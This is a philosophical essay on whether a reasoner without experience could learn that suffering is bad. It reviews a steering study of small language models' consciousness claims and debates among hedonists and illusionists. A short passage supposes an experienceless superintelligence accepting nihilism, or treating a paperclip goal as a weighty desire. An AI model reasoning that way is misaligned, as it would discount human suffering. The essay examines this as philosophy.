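Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) come much closer in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*. They studied three small models from 2024, which are far less capable than the leading systems of 2026. They adjusted the models' internal activity to make the models more inclined to say they were conscious. They then asked them to answer questions on a scale from 0 to 10, such as whether a cheetah experiences emotions or the wind has intentions. Each model answered each question 100 times. For comparison, the researchers had answers from 500 people in the United States to all the questions except those about humans and about the model itself.

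| What the models rated | Usual model | Model shifted towards claiming consciousness | People's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 2.17 | 7.04 | not asked |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology, such as cars and televisions | 1.88 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Mountains, the ocean, trees and the wind | 2.26 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.11 | not asked |

The models' ratings of human minds hardly changed, but their ratings of everything else rose a great deal, including those of animals, which the usual models had rated much lower than people do. The models remained about as good at working out what characters in a story believe and want.

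Kim and colleagues think that training models to deny their own consciousness has the side effect of making them attribute less mind to animals and other non-human things. When the researchers weakened the effects of the models' safety training, without specifically targeting consciousness, the models' ratings of animals' minds rose from 4.04 to 5.59. An earlier study by an overlapping team, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), found a similar pattern. But Kim and colleagues say they have not yet shown that the change in what models say about themselves causes the change in what they say about other things.

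The adjustment may have made the models more likely to say yes to any question about hidden minds and forces, in which case the higher ratings for animals don't show that the models had learned anything about animals from "their own case". In the table, the models rated everything at about 7 after the shift, so a television scored nearly as high as a human being. Their ratings for animals moved closer to people's, but their ratings for technology, which had almost matched people's, ended up about five points away. They also became more likely to say that ghosts, werewolves and other supernatural things exist.

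Before any adjustment, the larger of Google's two Gemma models rated itself 0.00 on average for consciousness and 0.00 for sentience, which the question defined as being capable of felt states such as pleasure and pain. Yet it rated human minds at 7.72, the highest figure of the three models. When the researchers made it more likely to call itself conscious, its rating of human minds fell to 6.84. This model is a little like the AI that Hoel hopes for, which would doubt its own experience without doubting that humans have theirs.

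This offers little reassurance. The researchers asked only whether humans have minds of their own, have intentions, and experience emotions, and did not ask about pain. An illusionist could rate humans highly on at least the first two questions, and even on the third if "emotions" means the functional kind. A reasoner that dismissed every report of felt agony could therefore rate humans much as the Gemma model did.

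The Gemma model's strong tendency to attribute minds to humans also has an obvious source. People write on the assumption that other people have minds, and developers who train a model to say that it has no feelings have no reason to train it to say the same of its users. Its training led the model to deny its own experience and affirm ours, whereas the reasoner in the argument would examine itself and look for the best explanation of what people say.

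## How do hedonists argue from felt pain to real badness?

Step 4 of the argument holds that the case for thinking suffering is intrinsically bad rests on how it feels. Two hedonist philosophers have defended a similar claim in detail, arguing that feeling pain or pleasure reveals a moral fact. If they are right, the person at the stove learns something about ethics from the burn, and a reasoner that has never felt anything can't learn it the same way.

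### An argument for giving up morality

Neil Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, begins with an argument that people should have no moral beliefs at all. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

1. Whenever people disagree about morality, at least one side is wrong.
2. People disagree about morality a great deal.
3. If people make a great many errors about some topic, they should keep only the beliefs about it that they formed in a reliable way.
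4. If people make a great many errors about morality, they have no reliable way of forming moral beliefs.
5. So people make a great many errors about morality (from 1 and 2).
6. So they should keep only the moral beliefs that they formed in a reliable way (from 3 and 5).
7. So they have no reliable way of forming moral beliefs (from 4 and 5).
8. So they should give up all their moral beliefs (from 6 and 7).

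Premise 1 assumes that moral questions have objective answers. For premise 2, Sinhababu's most vivid evidence comes from the *Odyssey*. Near the end, Odysseus's son Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. In the poem, this is a minor event on the way to a happy ending. Sinhababu doubts that differences over facts explain such moral disagreements. People who already thought that men should rule women, for example, found it easy to believe that women were less rational.

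Premise 3 expresses ordinary caution. For example, investors disagree widely about which shares will beat the average, so someone without unusually good information should stay agnostic.

The reasoning behind premise 4 is that any way of thinking that produced most moral beliefs must also have produced much of the error. That rules out moral intuition, even if intuition is reliable in mathematics. It also rules out the usual method of moral philosophers, who adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together, because fitting one discredited belief to another doesn't make either more credible. Analysing moral concepts is reliable, but it can show only how the concepts relate to one another, not that anything is good.

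A method that produced only a small share of people's moral beliefs could still be reliable. Sinhababu knows of only one such method, *phenomenal introspection*, which means attending to an experience to find out what it is like. Someone looking at a lemon can notice that their experience of yellow is bright. In the same way, he says, someone enjoying a meal can notice that their experience is good, and someone in pain can notice that theirs is bad. He reports that when he occasionally doubts whether pleasure is really good, he eats or drinks something pleasant-tasting and is convinced again.

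So he rejects premise 4 only because of this one exception. People may keep the belief that pleasure is good and displeasure bad, along with whatever follows from it. They should doubt every other moral claim, though they need not deny it.

### From loudness to goodness

This argument works only if introspection is reliable about goodness. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu measures a method's reliability by the proportion of the beliefs it produces that are true. Introspection has a good record on non-moral matters, such as whether a sound seems loud, and he infers that it is reliable on moral ones too. He compares this to Galileo, who had reason to trust his telescope about Jupiter's moons because it had proved accurate about distant things on Earth.

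The comparison assumes that we can introspect goodness as we can introspect loudness. But "It is good that this experience exists" seems to claim more than "This feels nice", which describes an experience, and the evidence that introspection is reliable comes from such descriptions.

Sinhababu recognizes that he must show that pleasure's goodness is moral. He proposes that a morally good state of affairs is one that hope and delight represent accurately. He then suggests that feelings represent things by resembling them. For example, someone who feels sad along with a sad friend has an accurate sense of the friend's mood. On this account, hope and delight accurately represent pleasure because they are pleasant, so pleasure has moral value. But he doesn't defend the account, because a defence "would outlast my readers' patience". Someone who thinks that horror at a massacre is about the killing,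 and not only about the displeasure it causes, has no reason yet to accept the account.

### Badness as a feeling

In *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, Sharon Hewitt (2008) argues that intrinsic badness is itself something people feel, which would leave no gap between the feeling and the value. She later defended this view in *The feeling of value* (2016), under the name Sharon Hewitt Rawlette.

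She thinks that pain, fear, disgust and despair all share one felt quality, and that "badness" is the only accurate word for it. People get their concept of intrinsic badness from feeling this quality, much as they get their concept of red from seeing red. So in her view, calling agony bad describes what it feels like.

Hewitt imagines a scientist listing every quality in human experience. After writing down the colours, sounds and smells, the scientist is left with two qualities that can only be listed as "good" and "bad". David Hume held that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Hewitt agrees that no value judgment follows from value-free descriptions, but she thinks an accurate description of pain is already a value judgment.

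Hewitt's main opponents say that the badness lies in how people react to pain. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, for example, holds that pains are sensations people are inclined to fight. Hewitt agrees that the bare sensation isn't bad, because people on morphine, like the lobotomy patients, often say that their pain no longer bothers them. But she thinks the reaction that morphine removes is also a feeling, and that the badness is in that feeling.

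Hewitt separates the feeling from behaviour by imagining a woman who smiles, sighs and asks for more whenever someone pricks her with a pin, while inwardly she is desperate for it to stop. An opponent could say that the woman's aversion consists in silently planning to escape. Hewitt answers that newborn babies can't plan, yet most people believe they feel pain. She admits this isn't conclusive.

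She also cites experiments by the physiologist Michel Cabanac. Volunteers rated unlike experiences, such as being cold and playing a video game, on a single scale of pleasure and displeasure. When they chose between combinations, they tended to pick the one with the highest total rating. Hewitt thinks this makes a common felt quality more plausible, though only introspection could confirm it. The reasoner could repeat these experiments and learn that human brains use a common scale to compare options, but it would have no way to tell that the scale is felt.

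The best-known objection to any definition of "good" comes from G. E. Moore. He argued that if "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasure is good would be as pointless as asking whether pleasant things are pleasant, and it plainly isn't. Hewitt replies that the question seems sensible because "good" also covers consequences. For example, the pleasant taste of cough medicine is bad if it leads a child to drink the whole bottle. She thinks once people set aside consequences, and any guilt or disgust they associate with pleasure, they will find it incoherent to deny that pleasure is good. Anyone who does this and still finds Moore's question sensible will not accept her definition.

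### What the reasoner has left

Hewitt compares someone who has never felt badness to a person blind from birth, who can't learn what colour is like from a description. She assumes all her readers have felt badness, and suspects that a person who couldn't feel it would think and behave very differently from everyone else. On her account, a reasoner that has never felt badness lacks both the basic concept of it and the evidence for it. Balog thinks something similar about Zombie-Mary.

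Sinhababu's argument leaves a superintelligence without experience worse off than most moral theories would. It can follow steps 1 to 8 as well as anyone, and it knows more history. But it has no experience to introspect, so it can't use his one exception to premise 4 and reaches step 8 with no moral beliefs. Philosophers who trust moral intuition can hope that it would come to see that torture is wrong, much as it sees that a proof is valid, but Sinhababu rejects intuition for everyone.

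He could reply that the reasoner can learn from people who do have feelings. He says that trusting others about morality is exactly as reliable as what they say. If introspection shows people that pain is bad, the reasoner could take their word for it, as a blind person can learn from others that tomatoes are red. It could also test human introspection by checking whether reports of loudness and brightness match people's brain activity. But a match would show only that people report their brain states accurately, and the reasoner would still not know whether those states are felt.

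People also disagree about what they find when they introspect. Alan Fuchs, whom Hewitt quotes, finds it obvious that pleasures have no felt quality in common. Sinhababu can explain why some people call sexual pleasure bad, since guilt or disgust may obscure what they would otherwise find by introspection. That explanation doesn't fit Fuchs, who looked for a shared quality and reported that he couldn't find one. If disagreement counts against moral intuition, it should count somewhat against introspection of value too. Sinhababu could fairly reply that this dispute is much narrower than the ones about slavery and genocide, and that hardly anyone in agony doubts that agony is bad. That is a good reply for severe pain, but it doesn't show that the badness is moral.

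Even if the reasoner took people's word that suffering is bad, it might do nothing about it. Sinhababu denies that moral concepts have any built-in connection with motivation. Hewitt thinks that people who feel pain are moved to end it, but that even a fully rational agent may not be moved by someone else's pain. So neither supports the part of hedonist convergence on which intelligent systems would come to act on the discovery that suffering is bad.

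### Do the two beliefs fall together?

Sinhababu is willing to replace the argument from disagreement with Joyce's and Street's evolutionary arguments against moral beliefs, provided that they don't also undermine the belief that pleasure is good. He says that creatures who knew what they were experiencing perceived their surroundings better and survived more often, so evolution made introspection reliable. In his view, the belief that pleasure is good is a by-product of this reliable introspection.

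Illusionists can answer that a single mechanism produces our beliefs about both experience and value. If introspection presents the brain's evaluation of a burn as a simple quality, the person will believe both that the burn feels awful and that its awfulness is a real evil. This explains both beliefs without appealing to felt awfulness or real badness.

The by-product reply is weak against this. Natural selection would favor introspection that accurately identifies the most urgent signal, but it would not obviously favor accuracy about value, since a creature that thought burns were bad would avoid fire whether or not they were. Sinhababu makes much the same point against other moral beliefs, saying that accuracy about morality has no obvious survival value.

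A better reply starts with the identity theorist's answer to debunking arguments, which is that agony is a brain process and so helps cause the report. Hewitt and Sinhababu can add that badness also helps cause it, because they think badness is nothing over and above the feeling. Sinhababu compares pleasure and goodness to H2O and water.

This reply requires the brain process to be identical to the feeling, and the feeling to be identical to the badness. Realism about experience requires only the first identity. If the reasoner gave the first identity a probability of 0.5, and the second a probability of 0.5 assuming the first is true, the probability of both would be 0.25. If no one has ever felt anything, badness of the kind that Hewitt and Sinhababu describe doesn't exist, but people could really feel agony without its being bad in the moral sense.

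### Bad for whom?

Other critics accept that people feel pain but doubt that feeling it reveals its moral value. Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, rejects the claim that people have direct access to the badness of pain but not to other values. If badness is something beyond the feeling, being directly aware of the feeling doesn't make anyone aware of the badness. Hedonists then have the same trouble as everyone else in justifying beliefs about values that aren't part of the natural world. If badness is the feeling, being aware of the feeling still doesn't establish that the two are identical, just as drinking water doesn't establish that it is H2O. Sinhababu grants that someone can know one thing is present without knowing that something identical to it is present, and says that people should "introspect and see".

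Even if pain is bad in itself for the person who has it, it may not be bad from every point of view. David Bain (2017), in *Why Take Painkillers?*, makes a good case for the narrower claim that it is bad in itself for that person. He imagines Stan, who knows he will die painlessly within minutes and is walking barefoot on a beach, waiting for the moment the sun slips below the horizon. In one version of the story, he steps on a sharp stone and feels a brief, intense pain, which doesn't injure or upset him but makes him miss that moment. In the other, a rustle in the bushes distracts him and he misses it in the same way. Bain thinks the version with the stone is slightly worse for Stan, and that only the unpleasantness of the pain can explain why. The story doesn't show that a stranger, or a superintelligence, has any reason to prevent the pain.

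Hedonists also claim that nothing else is good, that more pleasure is always better, and that anyone who disagrees is making a mistake. Introspection seems unable to reveal all that. A person can enjoy pleasure as much as any hedonist and still not want to work hard for an extra million years of it. They may prefer their actual friends to simulated friends who would be better company. They needn't be confused about what pleasure is like, because how much it should matter in a person's life isn't part of how it feels. A hedonist who is sure that pleasure must be pursued may be mistaking their own attitude for part of the experience.

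Hedonists will say that these preferences rest on the intuitions that disagreement has already discredited. But that argument relies on the premise that one side of every moral disagreement is wrong. People who doubt that there is one correct set of goals for everyone won't accept that premise.

Hewitt argues that pain gives anyone able to help a reason to stop it. People in pain, she says, feel that it ought not to be happening at all, not just that they themselves have a reason to stop it. She adds that the felt badness is too simple to refer to any particular person, though she doesn't expect introspection to settle the matter. But a quality that refers to no one in particular doesn't necessarily give everyone a reason to act. A smoke alarm, for example, isn't addressed to anyone in particular, but it gives people in the next town no reason to leave their homes.

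Sinhababu argues that identical experiences must have identical intrinsic properties, so if a person's own pain is bad, the same pain is bad when anyone else has it. That seems right, but it shows only that the other person's pain is bad in the same way. If introspection shows me only that my pain is bad for me, I can infer only that your pain is bad for you.

### If pleasure and pain changed places

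Suppose the reasoner accepts that people have experiences, and that some experiences are good or bad by their very nature. It might still be unable to tell which are which. Pautz's imagined people who devour oranges that taste to them like rotten flesh illustrate what he calls the *normative harmony problem*, which is to explain why people's behaviour fits the reasons that their feelings give them. The problem arises for anyone who holds three views together:

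- Experiences are distinct from the physical and functional states of the brain.
- Some experiences are good or bad by their nature, and so give people reasons to want them to continue or stop.
- Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical one, so feelings add nothing to what moves the body.

On these views, two sets of laws linking brains to feelings would produce exactly the same behaviour.

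| What people do and say | Feeling if the laws match behaviour | Feeling if the laws are inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Snatch a hand from a stove and say "this is agony" | Agony | Bliss |
| Eat an orange, take another and say "this is great" | A sweet taste | A taste of rotten flesh |

The reasoner can observe only what is in the left-hand column, which both sets of laws predict perfectly. Simplicity doesn't help it choose between them, because "whatever people avoid feels good" is as simple a law as "whatever people avoid feels bad". Humans can appeal to their memories of pulling away from things that felt terrible, but the reasoner has no such memories. If it wanted to reduce real badness and had no other reason to favour the matching laws, it wouldn't know whether taking someone's hand off a hot stove would reduce that badness or increase it.

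One solution is to give up the third view and accept that feelings move the body. People would then pull away from a burn because it feels bad, and if burns felt wonderful, they would leave their hands on the stove. Hewitt is drawn to something like this. She thinks the experiences of red and yellow could be swapped without much effect, since people would learn to recognise bananas by their red look. But she suspects that people would make different decisions if good and bad feelings were swapped. She has no detailed account of how this would work. If feelings are non-physical, this solution also conflicts with step 2 of the argument, because the physical account of why people say "this is agony" would be incomplete.

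### The identity theorist's way out

Identity theorists avoid the problem by giving up the first view. They hold that the agony is the brain state, so there aren't two things whose agreement needs explaining. Pautz expects them to give up the second view as well, and to count a sensation as bad because the person who has it wants it to stop. If wanting it to stop is roughly being disposed to pull away, it is unsurprising that people pull away from bad sensations. The reasoner could discover this kind of badness from behaviour and brain scans without having felt anything.

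If pain is bad only because the creature feeling it minds it, then pain isn't bad in itself, and the same neural pattern wouldn't be bad in a creature that didn't mind it. Hewitt and Sinhababu can't accept this, since both want an account of badness that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. A reasoner would also learn nothing new from being told that people want their pains to stop.

Bain argues that no account based on desires captures why unpleasant pain is bad. One difficulty is saying exactly what is bad when people don't get what they want. Suppose a man's mother is ill and he wants her to be well. If the bad thing is the combination of the illness and his wish, he could remove it by ceasing to care. If the bad thing is the illness alone, then wanting something not to happen is enough to make it bad for the person who wants this.

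An identity theorist could try to keep objective badness by agreeing with Sinhababu that the brain state is bad by its nature. The reasoner would then have a complete description of something bad but no way to recognise it as bad. Sinhababu's case for identifying goodness with pleasure combines the unreliability of other moral beliefs with what introspection reveals, and the reasoner has only the first of these.

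Pautz rejects the identity theory, partly because he finds it "just obvious" that some experiences are good or bad by their nature. He doubts that illusionism would remove the problem. If having the illusion of pain gives people a reason to avoid that illusion, we still have to explain why the illusions worth avoiding are the ones people try to avoid.

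## If pain has no felt quality, can it still be bad?

If nobody feels anything, no burn has ever been bad in the sense Hewitt and Sinhababu mean. Step 5 of the argument is the further claim that the reasoner has no evidence that suffering is intrinsically bad. Most illusionists would like to resist that conclusion. They believe that nobody has ever been in agony as realists understand it, but they still take painkillers and object to torture.

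Kammerer, himself an illusionist, thinks that resisting it creates a difficulty, which he calls the *normative challenge*. He sets out the challenge using two theses about value and imaginary cases of men to whom strange things happen at night.

### Piotr, Zombie Piotr and Andrei

*Phenomenal Value* is the thesis that some ordinary felt states are enough by themselves to make a situation intrinsically good or bad, or would be if they existed. Illusionists, who deny that such states exist, can still accept this thesis, just as someone who doesn't believe in dragons can think that a dragon would be frightening.

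*Exclusive Phenomenal Value* adds that nothing in the real world is good or bad unless experience plays a part. It still allows that a happy life among real people is better than one that feels the same inside a machine, because other things can contribute to value alongside experience. Hedonists who think of pleasure and pain as feelings are committed to it, and so are many philosophers who aren't hedonists.

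Kammerer's thought experiment Pure Suffering supports the weaker thesis. Piotr wakes every night and spends an hour in the worst pain imaginable, unable to move or speak. Then he falls asleep, and by morning he has forgotten everything. The pain has no effect on his mood or behaviour. Almost everyone will think this is bad because of what Piotr feels, since the story leaves out screams, trauma and most other things that could make it bad.

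Zombie Piotr goes through the same hour with the same brain activity but no experience. In the functional sense, he still judges that everything is awful and longs for it to stop. Kammerer thinks this Pure Zombie Suffering is somewhat bad, but not as bad as what happens to Piotr.

Andrei's brain also does exactly what Piotr's does, but Andrei feels bliss, as someone would under Pautz's inverted laws. In this case, called Inverted Bliss-Suffering, Kammerer finds it unacceptable to say that Andrei's night is as bad as Piotr's.

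All three men are in the same functional pain. If their nights differ in value, the reasoner could scan all three brains without finding the difference. If illusionism is true, every night of pain is like Zombie Piotr's, and illusionists have to say how bad such a night is.

### Three answers and what they cost

An illusionist who accepts Exclusive Phenomenal Value has to be a nihilist and hold that nothing is good or bad. Some people find an imagined world of zombies worthless, though Kammerer says his own intuitions are unclear. He doesn't dismiss nihilism, which philosophers have also defended on other grounds, but he thinks it would be hard to live with. It may even be impossible to believe, because if nihilism is true, it is false that anyone ought to believe it.

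A superintelligence without experience would have little practical difficulty accepting nihilism, because it has no pains of its own to make the view hard to believe, and it can pursue its goals without thinking that anything is good.

A moderate illusionist accepts Phenomenal Value but thinks other things can also be bad, including functional pain. On this view, felt agony would be terrible, and functional pain, which is all anyone has, is bad but less so. To avoid saying that functional pain is less bad, the moderate would have to claim that something else always adds exactly as much badness as the missing feeling would have. Kammerer calls that an "amazing coincidence". So the moderate probably has to accept that torture and factory farming are not as bad as people thought.

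If illusionism made pain count for less, the effect on people's priorities would depend on whether anything matters apart from feelings. Suppose someone rates a month of agony at −100 and the destruction of a forest at −10, and illusionism leads them to divide the badness of pain by 20. The agony is now rated −5. If the forest matters only because of what people and animals feel, its loss is also divided by 20, to −0.5, and the agony is still ten times worse. If the forest matters for its own sake, its loss stays at −10 and is now worse than the agony.

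Kammerer leans towards the moderate answer. He thinks it would be very strange if such a large change in our view of the mind didn't change our view of value at all.

Conservative illusionists reject Phenomenal Value, so they think pain is just as bad without a felt quality. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues along these lines in *Does illusionism imply skepticism of animal consciousness?* (2022) that if phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist, its absence has no ethical implications. Conservative illusionists then have to explain away what nearly everyone thinks about Piotr.

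One explanation is that Piotr's night is bad because he hates it and wants it to stop, not because of how it feels. A masochist who enjoys a pain, for example, doesn't seem badly off. But Zombie Piotr and Andrei also hate their nights, in the functional sense. If that is all that counts, Andrei is as badly off as Piotr, even though he feels bliss. Kammerer suspects that people who like this explanation are tacitly thinking of *felt* dislike.

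The conservative could instead tell people not to trust their intuitions about Piotr. One way is to distrust every intuition about value, but this can lead back to nihilism. Kammerer prefers a subtler version, in which illusionists are under the same illusion as everyone else. Deep down they still believe they have felt pains, so when they imagine Zombie Piotr, they think he lacks something they have. But then the intuition should fade whenever an illusionist is fully convinced of illusionism, and it isn't obvious to Kammerer that it does.

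The reasoner would make a good test subject because it has never been under the illusion that pain has a felt quality. It would have no reason to rate Zombie Piotr's night as less bad than Piotr's, but it might not think either night was bad.

### What people imagine when they imagine Piotr

Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, argues that the comparison between Piotr and his zombie twin is misleading. To imagine Piotr's night, Frankish recalls the worst pain he has ever had, or imagines something worse, and adds the thought that it can't be described in functional terms. Similarly, someone who tries to imagine an animal powered by a vital force pictures an animal and adds the thought that it has such a force. If illusionism is true, the pain Frankish recalled was functional, so he has imagined Zombie Piotr's night and added some theory, which doesn't make the night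 worse.

On this account, zombie Piotr seems better off because people imagine him differently. They think of a few items such as "desires" and "judgments" instead of recalling a pain, and those items are a very crude sketch of an enormously complex state. If they could imagine that state in full, they would imagine the same thing they imagined for Piotr. The two nights would then be equally bad, with no coincidence to explain.

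Frankish also reverses the test and considers felt pain by itself. This requires removing all of the functional pain, not only the screams and memories. Piotr would then be relaxed, with no racing heart and no wish for relief. He could think about pleasant things and wouldn't believe he was in pain. Frankish doesn't think he can imagine this state as excruciating, and he certainly doesn't find it worse than functional pain without the feeling.

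This is a good reply on behalf of human illusionists, but it relies on memories of pain, which the reasoner doesn't have. When a human judges Zombie Piotr's state to be bad, they start from a pain they remember and extend that judgment to the functional description because it describes the same state. The reasoner could examine every neuron involved in that state, which people can't do, but it would still have only the description.

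### What would make functional pain bad?

Kammerer asks illusionists both to explain what makes pain bad and to justify the belief that it is bad. A person can justify a belief without explaining what makes it true. For example, someone can see that a car is yellow without knowing how its paint reflects light.

The leading explanation of why pain without feeling could be bad is that the creature in pain dislikes its state, or wants it to stop and isn't getting what it wants. Philosophers can define both dislike and desire by what they do, without mentioning feeling. A Kantian rule against treating people as mere means may explain what is wrong with torture, but it can't explain why Zombie Piotr's pain would be bad, because he is ill and nobody is using him. A list of firing neurons doesn't seem to explain why anything is bad either.

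Frankish offers a broader account of the same kind. Severe pain seizes attention, disrupts thought and leaves a person helpless, frightened and desperate for relief, and he holds that its badness consists in those reactions. He still counts this badness as intrinsic, because being in that condition is bad whether or not it leads to anything else. If he is right, the reasoner could measure how bad a burn is better than any doctor could.

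These accounts don't fit some common beliefs about pain. Surgeons use anaesthetics to prevent conscious pain, and hardly anyone worries about how the patient's brain may still be responding to the damage. But if frustrated desire makes pain bad, some unconscious processes might be bad too. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who shares this explanation of pain's badness but isn't an illusionist, accepts that unconscious pain is closer to conscious pain in this respect than people think.

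We must also ask whose desires count. Kammerer (2022), in *Ethics without sentience*, describes a scale that runs from bacteria, which on some views already value things in a rudimentary way, to humans, who care about something and want to go on caring. He thinks more sophisticated desires matter more. A reasoner that adopted this theory would have to decide where it belonged on the scale, because it has goals even though it has no feelings. If its goal was to make paperclips and it counted that goal as a sophisticated desire, it could conclude that running out of steel was a misfortune comparable to a burned hand. Lee (2022), in *Speciesism and Sentientism*, contrasts non-human animals, some of which clearly have interests, with entities that are not conscious, which suggests one way to block this conclusion. But a reasoner that denied experience to everyone couldn't use that distinction.

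### How would anyone know that it is bad?

Suppose the reasoner is told that functional pain is bad because it involves a frustrated desire. It can check that the desire exists and is frustrated, but it still needs a reason to believe that this is bad. Kammerer suspects that justifying such a belief is the hardest part of the challenge.

Realists can appeal to introspection as evidence that pain is bad. Some think it reveals the entire nature of a pain, including its badness, and others say only that it is fairly reliable. Illusionists can't easily make either claim, because they think introspection systematically misdescribes pain. A human who converts to illusionism therefore loses what seemed to be their best evidence that pain is bad. A superintelligence without experience never had that evidence, because it had no pains to introspect.

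People also judge that a pain is bad when they feel it, whatever they think pain is. Muehlhauser, whom Kammerer quotes, describes spraining an ankle at soccer, noticing nothing for five seconds and then feeling a rush of pain. He hopes that "whatever this is" doesn't happen to fish. Discovering that the pain was a purely functional state needn't change that hope. Muehlhauser offers this as one of his intuitions, not as his considered view. But Kammerer asks why people should trust such judgments, when many confident moral judgments from the past now look completely wrong. A superintelligence without experience could identify the state Muehlhauser was in, but it wouldn't start with the hope that fish are spared that state.

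A superintelligence without experience that has read everything people have written would have plenty of testimony that pain is bad, but little other evidence. People who say that pain is bad have usually learned it from their own pains, so if introspection is discredited, their testimony is too. Humans can rely on testimony less, because it only supplements what they know for themselves.

Kammerer doesn't see how careful thought about functional pain, which is a physical state, could be enough to show that it is bad. He adds that if this were the only way to find out, nobody could know that pain is bad until neuroscience had a correct theory of it. The superintelligence already has that theory, so it could at least try. It could work out everything that follows from its description of the brain, but it could conclude that pain is bad only by adding some premise about what badness is.

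Frankish thinks the belief that pain is bad is justified because states like severe pain reliably produce that belief. This argument is enough for someone who already accepts that helplessness, fear and desperation are bad. But a metal detector can reliably beep at coins without showing that coins are worth anything. Similarly, a superintelligence without experience could confirm that people call their state bad whenever they are helpless and desperate, and still not know what is bad about being helpless and desperate.

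Kammerer is most attracted to the idea that people know the badness of pain through empathy. Someone who sees another person in pain may grasp directly that it is bad, without first examining a pain of their own. This could explain why some readers feel sorry for Zombie Piotr. Kammerer isn't sure the idea will work, because people can also feel empathy for inanimate objects.

A reasoner without experience can't have empathy if empathy has to be felt. If a functional version is enough, designers could make a system that reacts to injured people much as a kind nurse does, but they could also make one that reacts the same way to broken chairs. A reasoner that knew how it had acquired its empathy would therefore have to ask whether the things it reacted to were actually bad, and it would need some other source of knowledge to answer.

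The reasoner might do better to start from its own goals. Kammerer says desires seem important because what a creature desires starts to matter to it. In a functional sense, some things matter to the reasoner too, since it makes plans and works around obstacles. It could recognise that the burn matters to the person at the stove roughly as a failed plan matters to the reasoner. That might persuade it that the burn is bad *for that person*. Like the hedonists, it would need a further argument to conclude that anyone else has a reason to help.

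### Physicalists who believe in experience

In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer argues that this problem affects nearly every physicalist, not only illusionists. If the mind is physical, then either phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist or it is a brain process that introspection misdescribes, for instance as something non-physical that people know directly. In either case, he argues, it probably doesn't have the special moral importance that people give it.

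His *argument from indeterminacy* concerns creatures unlike us. Suppose a human pain is conscious because the brain broadcasts information about it to systems for memory, speech and planning. In humans, this broadcasting is also a particular kind of neural activity. A bird or a robot might have something like the broadcasting without those neurons. If consciousness is just such processes, there may be no fact about whether the bird's version is similar enough to count as conscious, and people would have to decide whether to apply the word. But it seems wrong for the bird's moral status to depend on that decision.

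His *argument from justification* extends the worry about introspection. The badness of pain seemed more certain than any other value because people seemed to find it just by attending to a pain. If introspection misdescribes pain, they lose that reason for certainty. Pain could still be bad, but people would have to treat that belief as cautiously as other moral convictions, which can be wrong, as was many ancient Greeks' conviction that slavery was acceptable.

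Kammerer also guesses at how experience acquired its special role. People once thought goodness and badness were in things, such as the cool drink or the dangerous animal. When they came to doubt this, they moved value into their own pleasures and pains, much as they moved colours from objects into the mind. He thinks physicalists now have to give up this view too, and he would base ethics on desires instead.

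In *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, Dung rejects both arguments. He thinks consciousness would be widely indeterminate only if our concept of it included almost nothing about what it does. If the concept includes ordinary beliefs, such as the belief that a being that reports an object is usually conscious of it, these can help settle what "consciousness" refers to. In the same way, descriptions such as "transparent and odourless" helped people pick out water long before they knew about H2O. A few borderline cases would remain, but Dung points out that physicalists will find borderline cases of desire and rationality too.

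On justification, Dung observes that people can reliably know by introspection when they are in pain or looking at a red tomato. Introspection goes wrong when it makes experience seem like something that couldn't be physical. The judgment that pain is bad doesn't conflict with physicalism, so he sees no reason to count it among introspection's mistakes.

In *Sentientism still under threat*, Kammerer (2024) replies that Dung argues only that consciousness sometimes contributes to value, which is too weak a claim. Kammerer had challenged the stronger view that consciousness makes a *distinctive* contribution, so that conscious pain is much worse than its closest unconscious equivalent.

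He also doubts that ordinary beliefs can settle what "consciousness" refers to, because they conflict. Many people think they would stay conscious if surgeons gradually replaced their neurons with silicon parts that did the same job, which suggests that function is what matters. Yet many also think that a nation whose people together imitated the workings of a brain would not itself be conscious, which suggests that neurons matter. The belief that consciousness is one definite thing doesn't settle the question either, since someone who keeps meeting a pair of identical twins and takes them for one man called Bob is also sure that Bob is one definite person.

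Kammerer has three replies about introspection:

- A belief that people hold with exceptional certainty is easier to damage. One error in the Bible is a disaster for someone who thought it infallible, but not for someone who expected a mixture of truth and error.
- One of the things introspection gets wrong is that people know their pains immediately, and this is probably why the badness of pain seemed so certain.
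- To say that pain has a distinctive value is to give it a property that sets it apart from everything non-conscious. In that respect it resembles the claim that pain is non-physical, which physicalists reject.

He seems right that physicalists can't keep the special certainty. But he concedes that it is hard to say how much justification remains, and his reply gives no reason to find the badness of pain less credible than other moral beliefs. If Dung is right that introspection of value is reasonably reliable, people's reports that pain is bad still carry some weight as testimony, though the reasoner can't check them independently.

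The talk *It probably doesn't matter whether software can be made sentient* makes a related argument that may help the person at the stove. Two physicalists could agree on everything about how a computer is built and how it works, but disagree about whether it is conscious. They would disagree only about which of its properties the word "conscious" refers to, and that can't settle whether the computer matters morally for its own sake. If this is correct, it should also apply to the reasoner's choice between illusionism and identity theory. The same brain processes follow the burn on either view, so the person can't matter less just because the reasoner doesn't call one of those processes "agony".

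### Balog's charge

Balog thinks illusionism is harmful as well as false. She expects people who stop believing in experience to see other humans as most of us now see robots, and thinks that anyone who stops believing in moral worth will stop caring. In one study she cites, the more capacity for experience people attributed to a creature, the more they wanted to avoid harming it. In another, belief in a soul was correlated with helping others. She says that if illusionism were true, we would have to accept the damage for the sake of truth.

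The studies are weak evidence about illusionists. They report correlations, and Balog offers the link to illusionism only as a hypothesis. An illusionist would also agree that a whimpering dog is in pain, and would disagree with Balog only about what that pain consists in. *Defending Sentientism* likewise notes that neither Frankish nor Dennett denies that suffering exists.

Frankish says that pain matters just as much once we correct our description of it. Hippocrates denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction without denying that people had seizures. Illusionists also don't want people to stop talking about what their experiences are like. Frankish compares such talk to the icons on a computer screen, which are useful as long as nobody mistakes them for a view of the computer's inner workings.

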